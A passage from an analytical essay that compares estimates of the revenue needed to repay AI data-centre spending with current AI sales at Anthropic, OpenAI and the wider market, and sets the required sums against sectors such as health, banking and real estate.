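The public debate on this is mostly about depreciation. Critics accuse the hyperscalers of spreading the cost of chips over too many years. The investor Michael Burry estimated in November 2025 that the big AI spenders would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. The same figure appears on investors' blogs, including in anomalyinvestments' *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*, which says that depreciation schedules set in 2023 are already out of date.

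Whether Burry is right matters to anyone who values these companies by their reported profits, but changing a depreciation schedule doesn't change how much cash the companies spend or receive. How much customers must pay depends on how long the chips earn money, so rental markets provide more useful evidence than company accounts.

*When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, by the investment firm Research Affiliates, uses rental prices to work out what a single GPU earns in each year of its life. The chip earns a substantial return for the first three years. In the fourth, its rent no longer covers its full cost, including the return on the money invested, but the owner keeps it running because the rent still exceeds the operating cost. Research Affiliates concludes that a GPU's productive life is closer to three years than to the five commonly used in accounts. It adds that short-term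 rental prices can overshoot in both directions, and that hyperscalers may keep their chips busier or borrow more cheaply than the firms that rent out chips.

The companies assume in their accounts that servers last five or six years. Alphabet uses six years, as Van Nieuwerburgh does. Within weeks of each other in early 2025, Amazon cut the life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was moving faster, and Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half. Nvidia told its critics in November 2025 that customers depreciate its chips over four to six years on the basis of experience, and that chips it launched in 2020 were still in heavy use. Nvidia has an interest in the answer, and heavy use is also compatible with Research Affiliates' finding, since an old chip can run all day and earn very little.

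The shortage of computing power in 2026 has made chips more valuable. Anthropic has signed $530 billion of data-centre leases and is pressing its partners to finish sooner because, according to The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, every server could be extremely profitable as soon as it is switched on. However, these are Anthropic's profits as a tenant, in a year when computing is scarce. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that today's shortage "cannot establish what pricing will look like" once the data centres under construction open.

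The two sides are closer than the table of lives suggests, because a chip's earnings decline gradually instead of stopping on a particular day. If the cash from the campus's $5.6 billion of computing equipment falls by 30% a year, the equipment must bring in $2.4 billion in the first year and $0.4 billion in the sixth to earn 10% over six years. The average is $1.18 billion a year, slightly less than the $1.29 billion that the formula gives for level earnings, because more of the money comes early. A company that owns chips of every age would therefore need about the same total each year as it would if each chip's earnings were level.

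A chip that works for six years can still be a bad purchase if it earns too little in the early years. If the equipment earns the level amount, $1.29 billion, in its first year and its earnings then fall 30% a year, the owner recovers only 54% of the investment after allowing for the 10% return.

The $5.7 trillion figure is therefore too pessimistic given the rental evidence, since it assumes that equipment earns nothing after three years. The $3.55 trillion figure holds only if owners can charge much more than the average while their chips are new, as they could in 2026. Scarce electricity could also shorten chips' lives. At a site that can't get more power, the owner may replace an old chip that still covers its running costs, because a new one would make better use of the same power.

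### Whether 188 gigawatts will exist

The formula gives the revenue needed per gigawatt, which reaches trillions when multiplied by a very large number of gigawatts. The economist Shane Greenstein objects to that number of gigawatts. In *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast* (2026), he disputes the same model's estimate that data centres will absorb about 3% of American GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh's October version puts the average share at 3.2% a year from 2025 to 2032.

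Greenstein says this would require a massive redirection of materials and labour, and thinks it unlikely. He traces the figure to an appendix, where Van Nieuwerburgh builds a scenario from a consulting firm's data on thousands of planned and existing projects. Greenstein notes that the total changed by more than $1 trillion between two drafts. He worries that officials will treat the scenario as a forecast when they plan power lines or grant tax breaks. A scenario shows what follows from a set of assumptions, while a forecast must also allow for rising prices, equipment shortages, local politics and competitors' reactions, and attach probabilities to the outcomes.

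He thinks about half of the 3.2% is plausible. Under Van Nieuwerburgh's other assumptions, half the build-out would need about $1.8 trillion in sales a year.

The October version partly answers Greenstein because it already reduces the announced projects to allow for cancellations and downsizing. In the podcast interview, Van Nieuwerburgh also tested the effect of faster economic growth. With real growth of 4% a year, the September draft's 3.63% of GDP would fall to about 3%. This accounts for a larger economy but doesn't show whether anyone can build so much.

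Figures in his March draft help explain Greenstein's doubts. The United States then had about 50 gigawatts of data centres in operation and another 36 under construction. Adding 188 gigawatts by 2032 would mean building nearly four times the capacity in operation, and most of that addition was still at the planning stage. The 36 gigawatts under construction are a firmer basis for an estimate. If all of them are AI campuses, they would need about $570 billion a year at 2025 prices.

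The same condition applies to the larger figure. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh counted all planned data centres and priced every gigawatt as if it were part of an AI training campus. Some of the planned sites will store files and host websites, using cheaper equipment. If the October scenario uses the same approach, its $3.55 trillion is somewhat too high for the capacity it covers.

Greenstein's objection doesn't change the revenue needed per gigawatt, so it does little to reassure an investor in a particular data centre. If the industry builds half as much, it needs half the revenue. The data centres that do open would also face less competition, which would help them charge enough to repay their cost.

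### Gartner's total through 2030

Gartner (2026) applies the same idea to the whole world and estimates that owners of AI data centres need a total of $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their capital spending and financing costs and earn 12%. It forecasts at most $3.6 trillion. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026), in Fortune, gives the capital spending behind this estimate as $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030, approaching $2 trillion a year by the end.

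The $8.5 trillion makes sense if revenue through 2030 has to pay for only the part of the equipment's life that falls before 2031. Chips installed in 2029 will still have years of use left. If that revenue had to repay all the spending, $8.5 trillion would look too small, because it exceeds the spending by only 13%, which would hardly pay for electricity and staff, let alone a 12% return.

The capital-recovery formula supports this reading. The calculation assumes spending of $0.5 trillion in 2025, $1 trillion in 2026 and $6 trillion over the next four years, with annual spending reaching $1.9 trillion in 2030. It also assumes a 12% return, a 50% margin and Van Nieuwerburgh's mix of equipment and buildings. The revenue needed through 2030 is then about $6 trillion if every purchase starts earning a year later, and about $9 trillion if it starts at once. Gartner's figure is inside that range,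 but it is a running total for a build-out that is still growing, so it can't be compared with Bain's $6 trillion for the single year 2031. On the same assumptions, the full $7.5 trillion of assets would need about $3.1 trillion of revenue a year once they are all in use.

The $4.9 trillion gap between the revenue Gartner thinks owners need and the revenue it expects them to get is larger than the loss it warns of. Gartner says that more than $3.5 trillion of spending could face impairment by the end of 2030 if companies keep spending at the present pace. Impairment means reducing an asset's value in a company's accounts because the asset can no longer earn back its cost. Dina (2026), in *AI infrastructure spending*, adds that Gartner expects the 12% return at the end of 2032 at the earliest. On that view, part of the missing revenue arrives late and the rest never arrives.

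Gartner's forecast of $3.6 trillion depends on how customers' money is split among the companies in the chain. Dina reports that less than half of AI revenue will go to providers that own significant infrastructure, because most companies born in the AI boom own little equipment. Hong gives a lower share, writing that revenue from AI software, services and consumer products will reach $4.4 trillion "by 2030" and that owners can count no more than 30% of it towards their investments.

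The $4.4 trillion is probably revenue for 2030 alone. It can't cover the same period as the $3.6 trillion, because 30% of it is only $1.3 trillion. Owners who received $1.3 trillion in 2030, and smaller amounts in earlier years, could plausibly collect $3.6 trillion over the whole period.

### J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs

J.P. Morgan's November 2025 estimate is by far the lowest. The bank's analysts wrote that earning a 10% return on the AI investment they expected through 2030 would take about $650 billion of revenue a year in perpetuity.

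The phrase "in perpetuity" largely explains why J.P. Morgan's figure of $650 billion a year is so low. Tunguz, in *the 4 trillion dollar ai data center debt wave*, puts total investment through 2030 at about $5 trillion, citing research by J.P. Morgan's asset-management arm and other firms. A 10% return on that sum would take $500 billion a year, leaving $150 billion for running costs and for replacing equipment. But if two-thirds of the money goes into computing equipment that lasts six years, replacement alone costs about $570 billion a year. On Van Nieuwerburgh's assumptions, $5 trillion of data centres needs about $1.9 trillion of sales a year, three times J.P. Morgan's figure. The $650 billion could be right if the equipment lasted almost forever, or if the bank expected much of the return from sources other than AI sales.

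An estimate attributed to Goldman Sachs, about $1.42 trillion in annual revenue by 2030, covers only the hyperscalers. Analysts' capex forecasts for the five companies total $5.2 trillion to $5.6 trillion for 2026 to 2030, which would require a little over $2 trillion a year in revenue under Van Nieuwerburgh's assumptions. Goldman's lower figure could reflect a margin above 70%, or an assumption that the companies' older businesses repay part of the spending, and it is hard to use without knowing which. Tunguz, a venture investor, uses a similar target of $1.35 trillion in five years' time.

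### The estimates side by side

A dash means that the estimate, as usually quoted, comes without that assumption.

| Estimate | Required revenue | What it repays | Period | Return | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn, July 2026 | $1.5 trillion | One year of data-centre spending by Nvidia's customers | Lifetime | None set | 50% |
| Cahn, total since ChatGPT | About $3 trillion | The same spending, 2023 to 2026 | Lifetime | None set | 50% |
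| Bain, 2025 | $2 trillion | Capex of $500 billion a year | Annual, 2030 | Implied by a ratio | Capex is 25% of sales |
| Bain, 2026 | $6 trillion | Capex of $1.5 trillion a year | Annual, 2031 | Implied by a ratio | Capex is 25% of sales |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, October 2026 | $3.55 trillion | Nearly $9 trillion for American data centres, 2025 to 2032 | Annual, in full use | 10% | 50% |
| Gartner, October 2026 | $8.5 trillion | $7.5 trillion of AI capex worldwide, 2025 to 2030 | Cumulative through 2030 | 12% | — |
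| Goldman Sachs | About $1.42 trillion | Hyperscalers' spending | By 2030 | — | — |
| J.P. Morgan, 2025 | $650 billion | AI investment through 2030 | Annual, in perpetuity | 10% | — |

The largest estimate is 13 times the smallest. Applying the same assumptions to each estimate's own spending shows how much of that gap comes from differences in definition. With a 10% return, a 50% margin, equipment that lasts six years and buildings that last 20, every $1 trillion of finished data centres needs about $390 billion of sales a year. Bain gives a yearly rate of spending, not a total, so the table below assumes that capex grows steadily from $780 billion in 2026 to $1.5 trillion in 2031.

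| Estimate | Spending to repay | Published figure | Yearly sales on the same terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn, July 2026 | $0.75 trillion | $1.5 trillion, lifetime | $0.3 trillion |
| Cahn, total since ChatGPT | $1.6 trillion | About $3 trillion, lifetime | $0.6 trillion |
| J.P. Morgan | About $5 trillion | $0.65 trillion a year | $1.9 trillion |
| Bain, 2026 | $6.7 trillion | $6 trillion a year | $2.6 trillion |
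| Gartner | $7.5 trillion | $8.5 trillion through 2030 | $2.9 trillion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | About $9 trillion | $3.55 trillion a year | $3.5 trillion |

The estimates differ mostly because they use different definitions. The four that look ahead to the early 2030s run from $0.65 trillion to $8.5 trillion as published, but from $1.9 trillion to $3.5 trillion on the same terms. The remaining differences in the last column follow the amount of spending, which ranges from $5 trillion to $9 trillion. Cahn's figures are lower because they cover only what companies have bought so far or are buying now. Spread over five years, they almost exactly match the sums in the last column, so Cahn and Van Nieuwerburgh agree about how much each dollar spent on data centres must earn.

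Applying the same assumptions to every estimate hides where they disagree. Accepting Greenstein's doubts would halve Van Nieuwerburgh's figure. Assuming that equipment lasts three years would raise any figure in the last column by about 60%, and assuming a margin (the share of sales left to pay for data centres) of one-third would raise it by half. Bain's estimate differs from the others mainly in its margin. The margin would have to fall from 50% to about 22% to turn $2.6 trillion into $6 trillion.

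A margin of 22% is less pessimistic than it sounds if it is a share of what final customers pay. Suppose data-centre owners receive 30 cents of each customer's dollar, the most Gartner expects according to Hong, and keep 70% of that after running costs. They would then have 21 cents to repay the data centre, which is close to Bain's figure. If a company such as Alphabet owns the data centre, develops the model and sells the product, much more of the dollar could go towards repayment, and $2.6 trillion would be a better estimate. Which estimate applies depends on how much of the AI market data-centre owners serve themselves.

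## What AI sells now

On common assumptions, estimates of the AI sales needed in the early 2030s range from $1.9 trillion to $3.5 trillion a year. Until recently, comparing these figures with actual sales meant relying mostly on leaks, because Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest developers that sell AI models, were both private companies. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, and its figures reach the press through its investors.

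### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its run-rate revenue, which is more widely quoted, was about $81 billion at 31 October. Anthropic calculates this by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and the monthly subscription fees by 12, then adding the two (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

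Four times the third quarter's revenue is $67.8 billion, which is below the run-rate mainly because sales were rising. The quarter's revenue goes back to July, while the run-rate reflects October alone. Ehsan puts the run-rate a month earlier at about $71 billion.

The filing warns that the $81 billion comes from internal data that no outside party has verified, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) notes, and that it can include sales to customers whom Anthropic later finds breaking its rules. Revenue could also drop quickly, because about 80% of sales in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and many of them can cut back with little or no notice. Anthropic doesn't depend on a handful of buyers, though. More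 than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier, and the research firm Sacra reports that customers outside the top five supplied 79% of third-quarter revenue.

OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its run-rate was about $50 billion at the end of September and still about the same at the end of November. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts that roughly 20% below the company's own expectations, which implies that it expected about $62 billion.

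OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the $50 billion figure. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it combines income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of usage. Four times third-quarter sales is $40 billion, so no quarter's results have matched the figure yet. If it is accurate and sales have been flat since September, OpenAI should report about $12.5 billion for the fourth quarter.

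### Gross and net revenue

In September 2026 several news outlets reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as about $70 billion. In October the reported figure dropped to $50 billion, although no customers had left. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traces the difference to sales made through cloud companies. Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud provider they already use, and the provider keeps part of the payment. If a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross reporting. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which is called net reporting. The $70 billion figure came from OpenAI's attempt to show investors its sales by Anthropic's method.

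Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on whether the seller is the principal in the sale, meaning it controls the service and is responsible for delivering it. Anthropic says it is the principal. OpenAI told its investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflated revenue by billions of dollars, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters reporting.

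According to the same article, 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and the two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales. If those proportions still hold, reporting revenue net of that share would lower Anthropic's total by about 7.5%.

| Run-rate revenue, September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| As each company reports it | $71 billion | $50 billion |
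| Both gross | $71 billion | about $70 billion |
| Both net | about $66 billion | $50 billion |

The reported figures put Anthropic more than 40% ahead. If both companies counted sales gross, they would be level, and if both counted net, Anthropic would lead by about a third. The companies differ in more than their accounting, because OpenAI's partners appear to keep a much larger share of sales than Anthropic's do. If the whole $20 billion gap is their share, they keep at least 29% of the sales they handle, a minimum that rests on the extreme assumption that every OpenAI sale goes through a partner.

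Gross sales are the better measure of the money available to repay data centres, because a cloud company can spend its share of those sales on its own buildings and chips. But a total that includes OpenAI's gross sales should leave that share out of the cloud company's revenue, to avoid counting it twice.

Gross reporting also makes losses look smaller as a percentage of revenue. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was 109% of its third-quarter revenue. If gross reporting raised that revenue by two-fifths, as it raises the run-rate, the same loss would be 78% of revenue.

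### Exponential View's count of the whole market

Other companies sell AI too, including the hyperscalers and thousands of software makers. In June 2026, the research group Exponential View tried to add up all AI sales. According to The AI Daily Brief's *How Big Is the AI Economy?* (2026), the researchers went through reports on more than 1,000 companies, gave more weight to the sources they trusted more, and counted each payment once, even if it appeared in more than one company's sales. Counting payments once turns the $1.95 of reported revenue in the earlier example back into the customer's $1.00.

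They found that AI companies had sales of $110 billion over the previous twelve months and were selling at a yearly rate of $175 billion by the end. The two figures are consistent if sales grew about 2.7-fold over the year, which is plausible given what the two big developers reported.

Anthropic and OpenAI probably made up about half of the $175 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that its run-rate had passed $47 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's run-rate at a reported $65 billion by the end of July and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in August. Interpolating between those dates gives a combined run-rate of roughly $90 billion in June. Every other company that mainly develops models was selling less than $1 billion a year when You and Bye last had figures, so most of the rest of the $175 billion must have gone to cloud companies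 and to software makers that build on other companies' models.

Exponential View's count is weakest on private companies, whose sales are known mostly from press reports and from run-rates that they choose to publish. Dubach's audit-quality total is much lower, at $63 billion to $73 billion. It is more certain but less complete, because it covers only business spending and leaves out consumers, who pay for a large share of OpenAI's subscriptions.

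Exponential View also found that AI revenue has exceeded depreciation on capital spending in every quarter since late 2025. Revenue must also cover electricity, staff and a return to investors, so The AI Daily Brief is too generous in taking this finding as a sign that the build-out is paying for itself.

### What the hyperscalers report

The hyperscalers own most of the data centres, but their accounts combine AI revenue with other revenue. Amazon's cloud business had revenue of $45.98 billion in the third quarter, up 39% on a year earlier, and Google's cloud business grew 103%, according to Ehsan. Much of this growth presumably came from AI, but not all of it.

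Some of Amazon's cloud growth also comes from Anthropic's spending. Sacra gives Anthropic's third-quarter computing expense as $9.9 billion, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) says such spending had risen 382% in a year, an increase of about $7.8 billion. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by about $12.9 billion over the same year. Outsiders can't work out Anthropic's share of that growth, because Amazon doesn't say how much of its cloud revenue comes from Anthropic, and Anthropic buys from several suppliers. But the share is clearly large enough that adding cloud growth to Anthropic's sales would count a good deal of money twice.

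Signed contracts have the same problem. Anthropic alone has promised its cloud partners at least $475 billion of future purchases, but its ability to keep those promises depends on its future sales, so the partners' order books don't prove demand. Kahn reports that, as of June, Anthropic's own customers had signed up for about $10.8 billion of service still to be delivered.

Advertising revenue is harder to attribute to AI. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, and in August it said they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). That is plainly AI revenue, since advertisers are paying to appear inside an AI product. Google's search advertising and Meta's advertising are much older, and neither company publishes how much AI improves them.

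Only the sales added by the newest AI systems should count toward paying for the new chips. If a company with $200 billion of advertising sales would have had $190 billion without those systems, AI earned $10 billion.

If AI sales exclude all advertising, the cost of data centres should exclude those that serve advertising. Estimates such as Bain's and Van Nieuwerburgh's include them. On the common assumptions of the previous section, each $100 billion of data centres that a company builds for its own advertising needs about $39 billion of extra advertising sales a year. Meta and Google could plausibly earn some of that, but a count of AI products sold would not include it.

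### What the sales cost

A company can raise its revenue by spending more than it takes in. The two developers' latest quarterly results differ greatly in how spending compares with income.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
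| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| The same margin a quarter earlier | 19% | −150% |

Both companies' adjusted figures leave out share-based pay. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that this pay came to $2.6 billion at OpenAI in the quarter. Including it gives the $13.5 billion. Anthropic's adjusted result also leaves out $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Those charges involved no cash, but share-based pay is a real cost to shareholders, so the unadjusted losses are the safer guide.

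Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares. When the company's value rose, so did the value of what it owed the noteholders. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss, though Anthropic did not have to pay that money. Its operating loss for the nine months was $1.26 billion, and its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash by Sacra's figures.

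Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of the year, or about 15 cents per dollar of its $16.28 billion revenue. That leaves the 85% margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Developing new models costs much more. Kahn reports another $9.7 billion for research computing, but that figure is more likely the total for both. Sacra's figures imply that computing cost about $5.6 billion in the second quarter. If the two costs added up to $12.1 billion for the half-year, computing would have cost $6.5 billion in the first quarter, more than all of Anthropic's operating expenses in that quarter.

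Either way, most of Anthropic's computing goes to research, which increases what data-centre owners receive from each dollar of its revenue. In the third quarter, computing took 58 cents of each dollar, about twice the maximum of 30 cents that Gartner expects owners to receive. If owners kept 70% of the 58 cents after running costs, they would have about 41 cents to repay the data centre, compared with the 21 cents calculated earlier from Gartner's figure.

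But the 58 cents depends on expensive short-term computing and on research spending, both of which may fall. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the quarter on short-term computing, which, according to the filing, "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. If Anthropic decided it had done enough research, the data-centre owners' share could fall towards the 15 cents that serving customers costs. A developer's high margin is good for its shareholders but not necessarily for the data-centre owners it pays. Competition might raise the owners' share by forcing prices down, since serving costs would then take up more of each dollar, but total sales would shrink unless customers used much more.

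OpenAI publishes no such breakdown. Excluding share-based pay, its costs were $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $2.50 in the second, though its loss in dollars grew. According to Forlini, it expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for nearly three years at that pace.

### Purchases that suppliers help to pay for

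Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and rent computing to it. As when Nvidia invests in its own customers, the money they invest can come back to them as sales before any final customer has paid. If Anthropic's next investors value it more highly, Amazon and Google can also report a profit on their stakes, as Amazon did in the second quarter, when its results included a $53.4 billion gain, mostly from Anthropic.

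As Ehsan says, this makes it hard to tell how much cloud demand would exist without the investments. One test is whether a developer could pay its cloud bills from its customers' money alone. Anthropic could have done so in 2026, since its sales were well above its computing costs and its operations brought in cash. It had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). So Anthropic mostly did not use the circular money to pay for its computing this year, though that money may have persuaded suppliers to build more.

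OpenAI fails the same test because its costs are more than twice its sales. Investors cover the difference, and some of them, such as Microsoft, also sell OpenAI computing. Cloud revenue from OpenAI is therefore weaker evidence of what final customers will pay than cloud revenue from Anthropic.

Exponential View's method keeps most, but not all, of this out of the total. A startup might collect $1 from its users while spending $2 of its backers' money on a developer's models. A careful count would include only the $1, but adding up the developers' sales would give $2. Neither company discloses enough about its largest buyers to show how common this is. In 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller, two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of its revenue.

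### Discounts and price cuts

Some sales depend on low prices. In June 2026 Anthropic agreed to let California's state and local governments use its Claude models at half price. Amazon had been getting Claude at close to a wholesale rate and will start paying by the token, like other large customers, in 2027. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes part of OpenAI's recovery to "aggressive price cuts". According to Anthropic's filing, lower prices and contract discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

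A low price is a subsidy only if it is below cost. Exponential View found that the average price per million tokens fell from $17 in mid-2024 to $2 two years later, but the cost of producing tokens has fallen too. Anthropic's 15 cents suggests that on average it charges paying customers several times what it costs to serve them, so it could cut prices a long way before losing money on each sale, though it couldn't then pay for its research.

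The evidence from OpenAI is less reassuring. Its revenue jumped when it cut prices, then stayed flat for two months, which insiders attribute to customers not increasing their spending, Landymore reports. Two months is too short to conclude much, particularly since a poorly received model came out during that time. Still, if revenue rises after price cuts but then stops growing, sales at today's prices may be a poor guide to what customers would pay at prices that cover all of a developer's costs.

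### An estimate for the end of November 2026

Exponential View's June figure is the best starting point because it covers the whole market and counts each dollar once. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue has risen from roughly $90 billion to $131 billion, using Anthropic's run-rate for the end of October and OpenAI's for the end of November. It is less clear how other companies' revenue has changed.

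If other sellers haven't grown, the total is now $175 billion plus the $41 billion that the two developers have added, or $216 billion a year. If the others have grown as fast as those two, it is about $255 billion. The midpoint is about $235 billion, which fits the estimate of nearly $200 billion that You and Bye quoted in August.

The range around this estimate is wide. Run-rates may overstate what companies will collect. Anthropic's and OpenAI's third-quarter sales, multiplied by four, come to $108 billion, compared with $131 billion from their run-rates. Scaling down the lower total in the same proportion gives about $180 billion. But Exponential View's yearly rate may have reflected sales over the whole second quarter, when the two developers were selling at only about $73 billion a year. In that case the market has grown more since then than the estimate assumes, and the total could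 be a little over $310 billion.

End-customer revenue from AI is about $235 billion a year as of the end of November 2026, with a likely range of $180 billion to $310 billion. This includes subscriptions, usage fees and AI software, whoever sells them. It excludes chips, servers and devices, and the extra advertising revenue that AI brings to Google and Meta. If that advertising revenue were $50 billion a year, which is a guess, including it would raise the estimate by about a fifth.

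## How the required sums compare with healthcare, banking, real estate and other sectors

AI's customers now pay about $235 billion a year. That would have to grow about sixfold to reach $1.5 trillion, 15-fold to reach Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.55 trillion and 25-fold to reach Bain's $6 trillion. Only a few industries take in that much. Comparing AI with them gives a sense of scale, as long as the figures measure the same thing.

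Bain's sum is a worldwide figure for 2031. Van Nieuwerburgh's would pay for data centres in the United States, but customers anywhere can use them, so it too should be compared with world totals. The third sum, $1.5 trillion a year, is close to the targets of Goldman Sachs and Tunguz. Cahn's figure is also $1.5 trillion, but it is a lifetime total, equal to about $0.3 trillion a year.

Economists measure a sector's size in several ways. Final spending is what people and governments pay for the finished product. Gross output is all of a sector's sales, which can include sales to other industries, according to *Gross Output by Industry* from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP. Value added is gross output minus what the sector buys from others.

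The last three columns of the table show each sector's size divided by a required sum, so 2.0 means that the sector is twice as large as AI would have to be.

| Where | Sector and measure | Year | Amount | ÷ $1.5 trillion | ÷ $3.55 trillion | ÷ $6 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Pay for all work, about half of GDP | 2023 | about $53 trillion | 35 | 15 | 9 |
| World | Health, total spending | 2023 | $10.6 trillion | 7.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
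| World | Banks, revenue before loan losses | 2025 | $6.4 trillion | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| World | All IT, spending | 2026 | $6.4 trillion | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| World | Crude oil, at $70 a barrel | recent | about $2.6 trillion | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| World | Software, spending | 2026 | $1.46 trillion | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| World | Telecoms, spending | 2026 | $1.35 trillion | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| World | Advertising, spending | 2025 | about $1.1 trillion | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
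| US | Wages and benefits, about half of GDP | 2025 | about $15.5 trillion | 10 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| US | Real estate, gross output | 2026 | $6.2 trillion | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| US | Health, total spending | 2024 | $5.3 trillion | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| US | Real estate, value added | 2026 | $4.4 trillion | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| US | Housing and utilities, final spending | 2025 | $3.9 trillion | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
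| US | Real estate, gross output without owners' notional rent | 2026 | about $3.5 trillion | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| US | Financial services and insurance, household spending | 2025 | $1.7 trillion | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| US | Software, business investment | 2025 | $0.77 trillion | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| US | Petrol and other energy goods, household spending | 2025 | $0.41 trillion | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| US | Advertising, spending | 2025 | about $0.4 trillion | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

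At $3.55 trillion a year, AI revenue would exceed what the world now spends on software and telecoms combined. At $6 trillion, it would be almost as large as banking, and larger than software, telecoms and crude oil combined. Among the world totals, only health spending and workers' pay are far above all three sums.

The figures for pay, oil and advertising are approximate. Workers receive roughly half of GDP, in the United States and worldwide. The world uses a little over 100 million barrels of oil a day, and including natural gas might add another $1 trillion to the oil figure. Advertising totals vary by more than $100 billion, depending on what the forecaster includes. These uncertainties are too small to change how the sectors compare with the required sums.

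### Health spending and bank revenue

World health spending was $10.6 trillion in 2023, or 10% of world GDP, according to the World Health Organization's *2025 GHED Launch Webinar* (2025). The United States spent $5.3 trillion in 2024, or 18% of its GDP, according to CMS, the federal agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid insurance programmes. Both totals include what hospitals pay for drugs, scanners and electricity, because patients, insurers and governments cover those costs when they pay for care.

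Official figures for one sector can differ by more than a trillion dollars. BEA (2026) puts household consumption of health care at an annual rate of $3.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, although that is a later period than the CMS figure covers. The BEA figure covers only services, so it excludes medicines from a pharmacy, which count as goods. The CMS total also includes investment, such as new hospital buildings, as the American Medical Association notes.

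Bank revenue is different because banks subtract the interest they pay. If a bank lends $100 at 6% and pays its depositors 4%, its borrowers pay $6 in interest, but the bank counts only $2 as revenue. A supermarket that did its accounts this way would report its mark-up and leave out the cost of the food. The $6.4 trillion for 2025 comes from *Global Banking Annual Review 2026*, a McKinsey preview by Dallerup, Dietz and colleagues (2026). The preview attributes 53% of revenue to lending and deposits, where banks mostly earn this kind of margin, and 47% to payments and the distribution of products such as investments, where they mostly earn fees.

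Bank revenue is counted after banks subtract their biggest cost, so it is closer to value added than most sectors' revenue is, and it understates what customers pay banks. On the other hand, much of the $6.4 trillion comes from companies, which pass the cost on in their prices. Some of it is therefore already counted in the $10.6 trillion of health spending, because hospitals have bank loans.

### Rent that nobody pays

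American real estate had gross output at an annual rate of $6.2 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. This combines $4.42 trillion of value added (St. Louis Fed, *Value Added by Industry*) and $1.78 trillion of purchases from other sectors (BEA, *Intermediate Inputs by Industry*). The sector also includes companies that rent out cars and equipment, but most of its output is rent, and much of that is notional rent that no one actually pays.

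BEA treats homeowners as landlords who rent to themselves. It estimates what each home would cost to rent and adds that sum, called imputed rent, to GDP. The National Association of Home Builders (2026) explains that without imputed rent, GDP would fall whenever a tenant bought the house they were renting, even though they still lived there.

A rough calculation shows how much of the sector this is:

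1. Housing other than farmhouses had an output of $3.11 trillion in 2024, according to DBnomics' *Table 7.4.5. Housing Sector Output, Gross Value Added, and Net Value Added*.
2. Homes that their owners live in account for about 77% of that housing's value added, judging by the inflation-adjusted series in BEA's *Real housing output*. If they have the same share of output, imputed rent was about $2.4 trillion.
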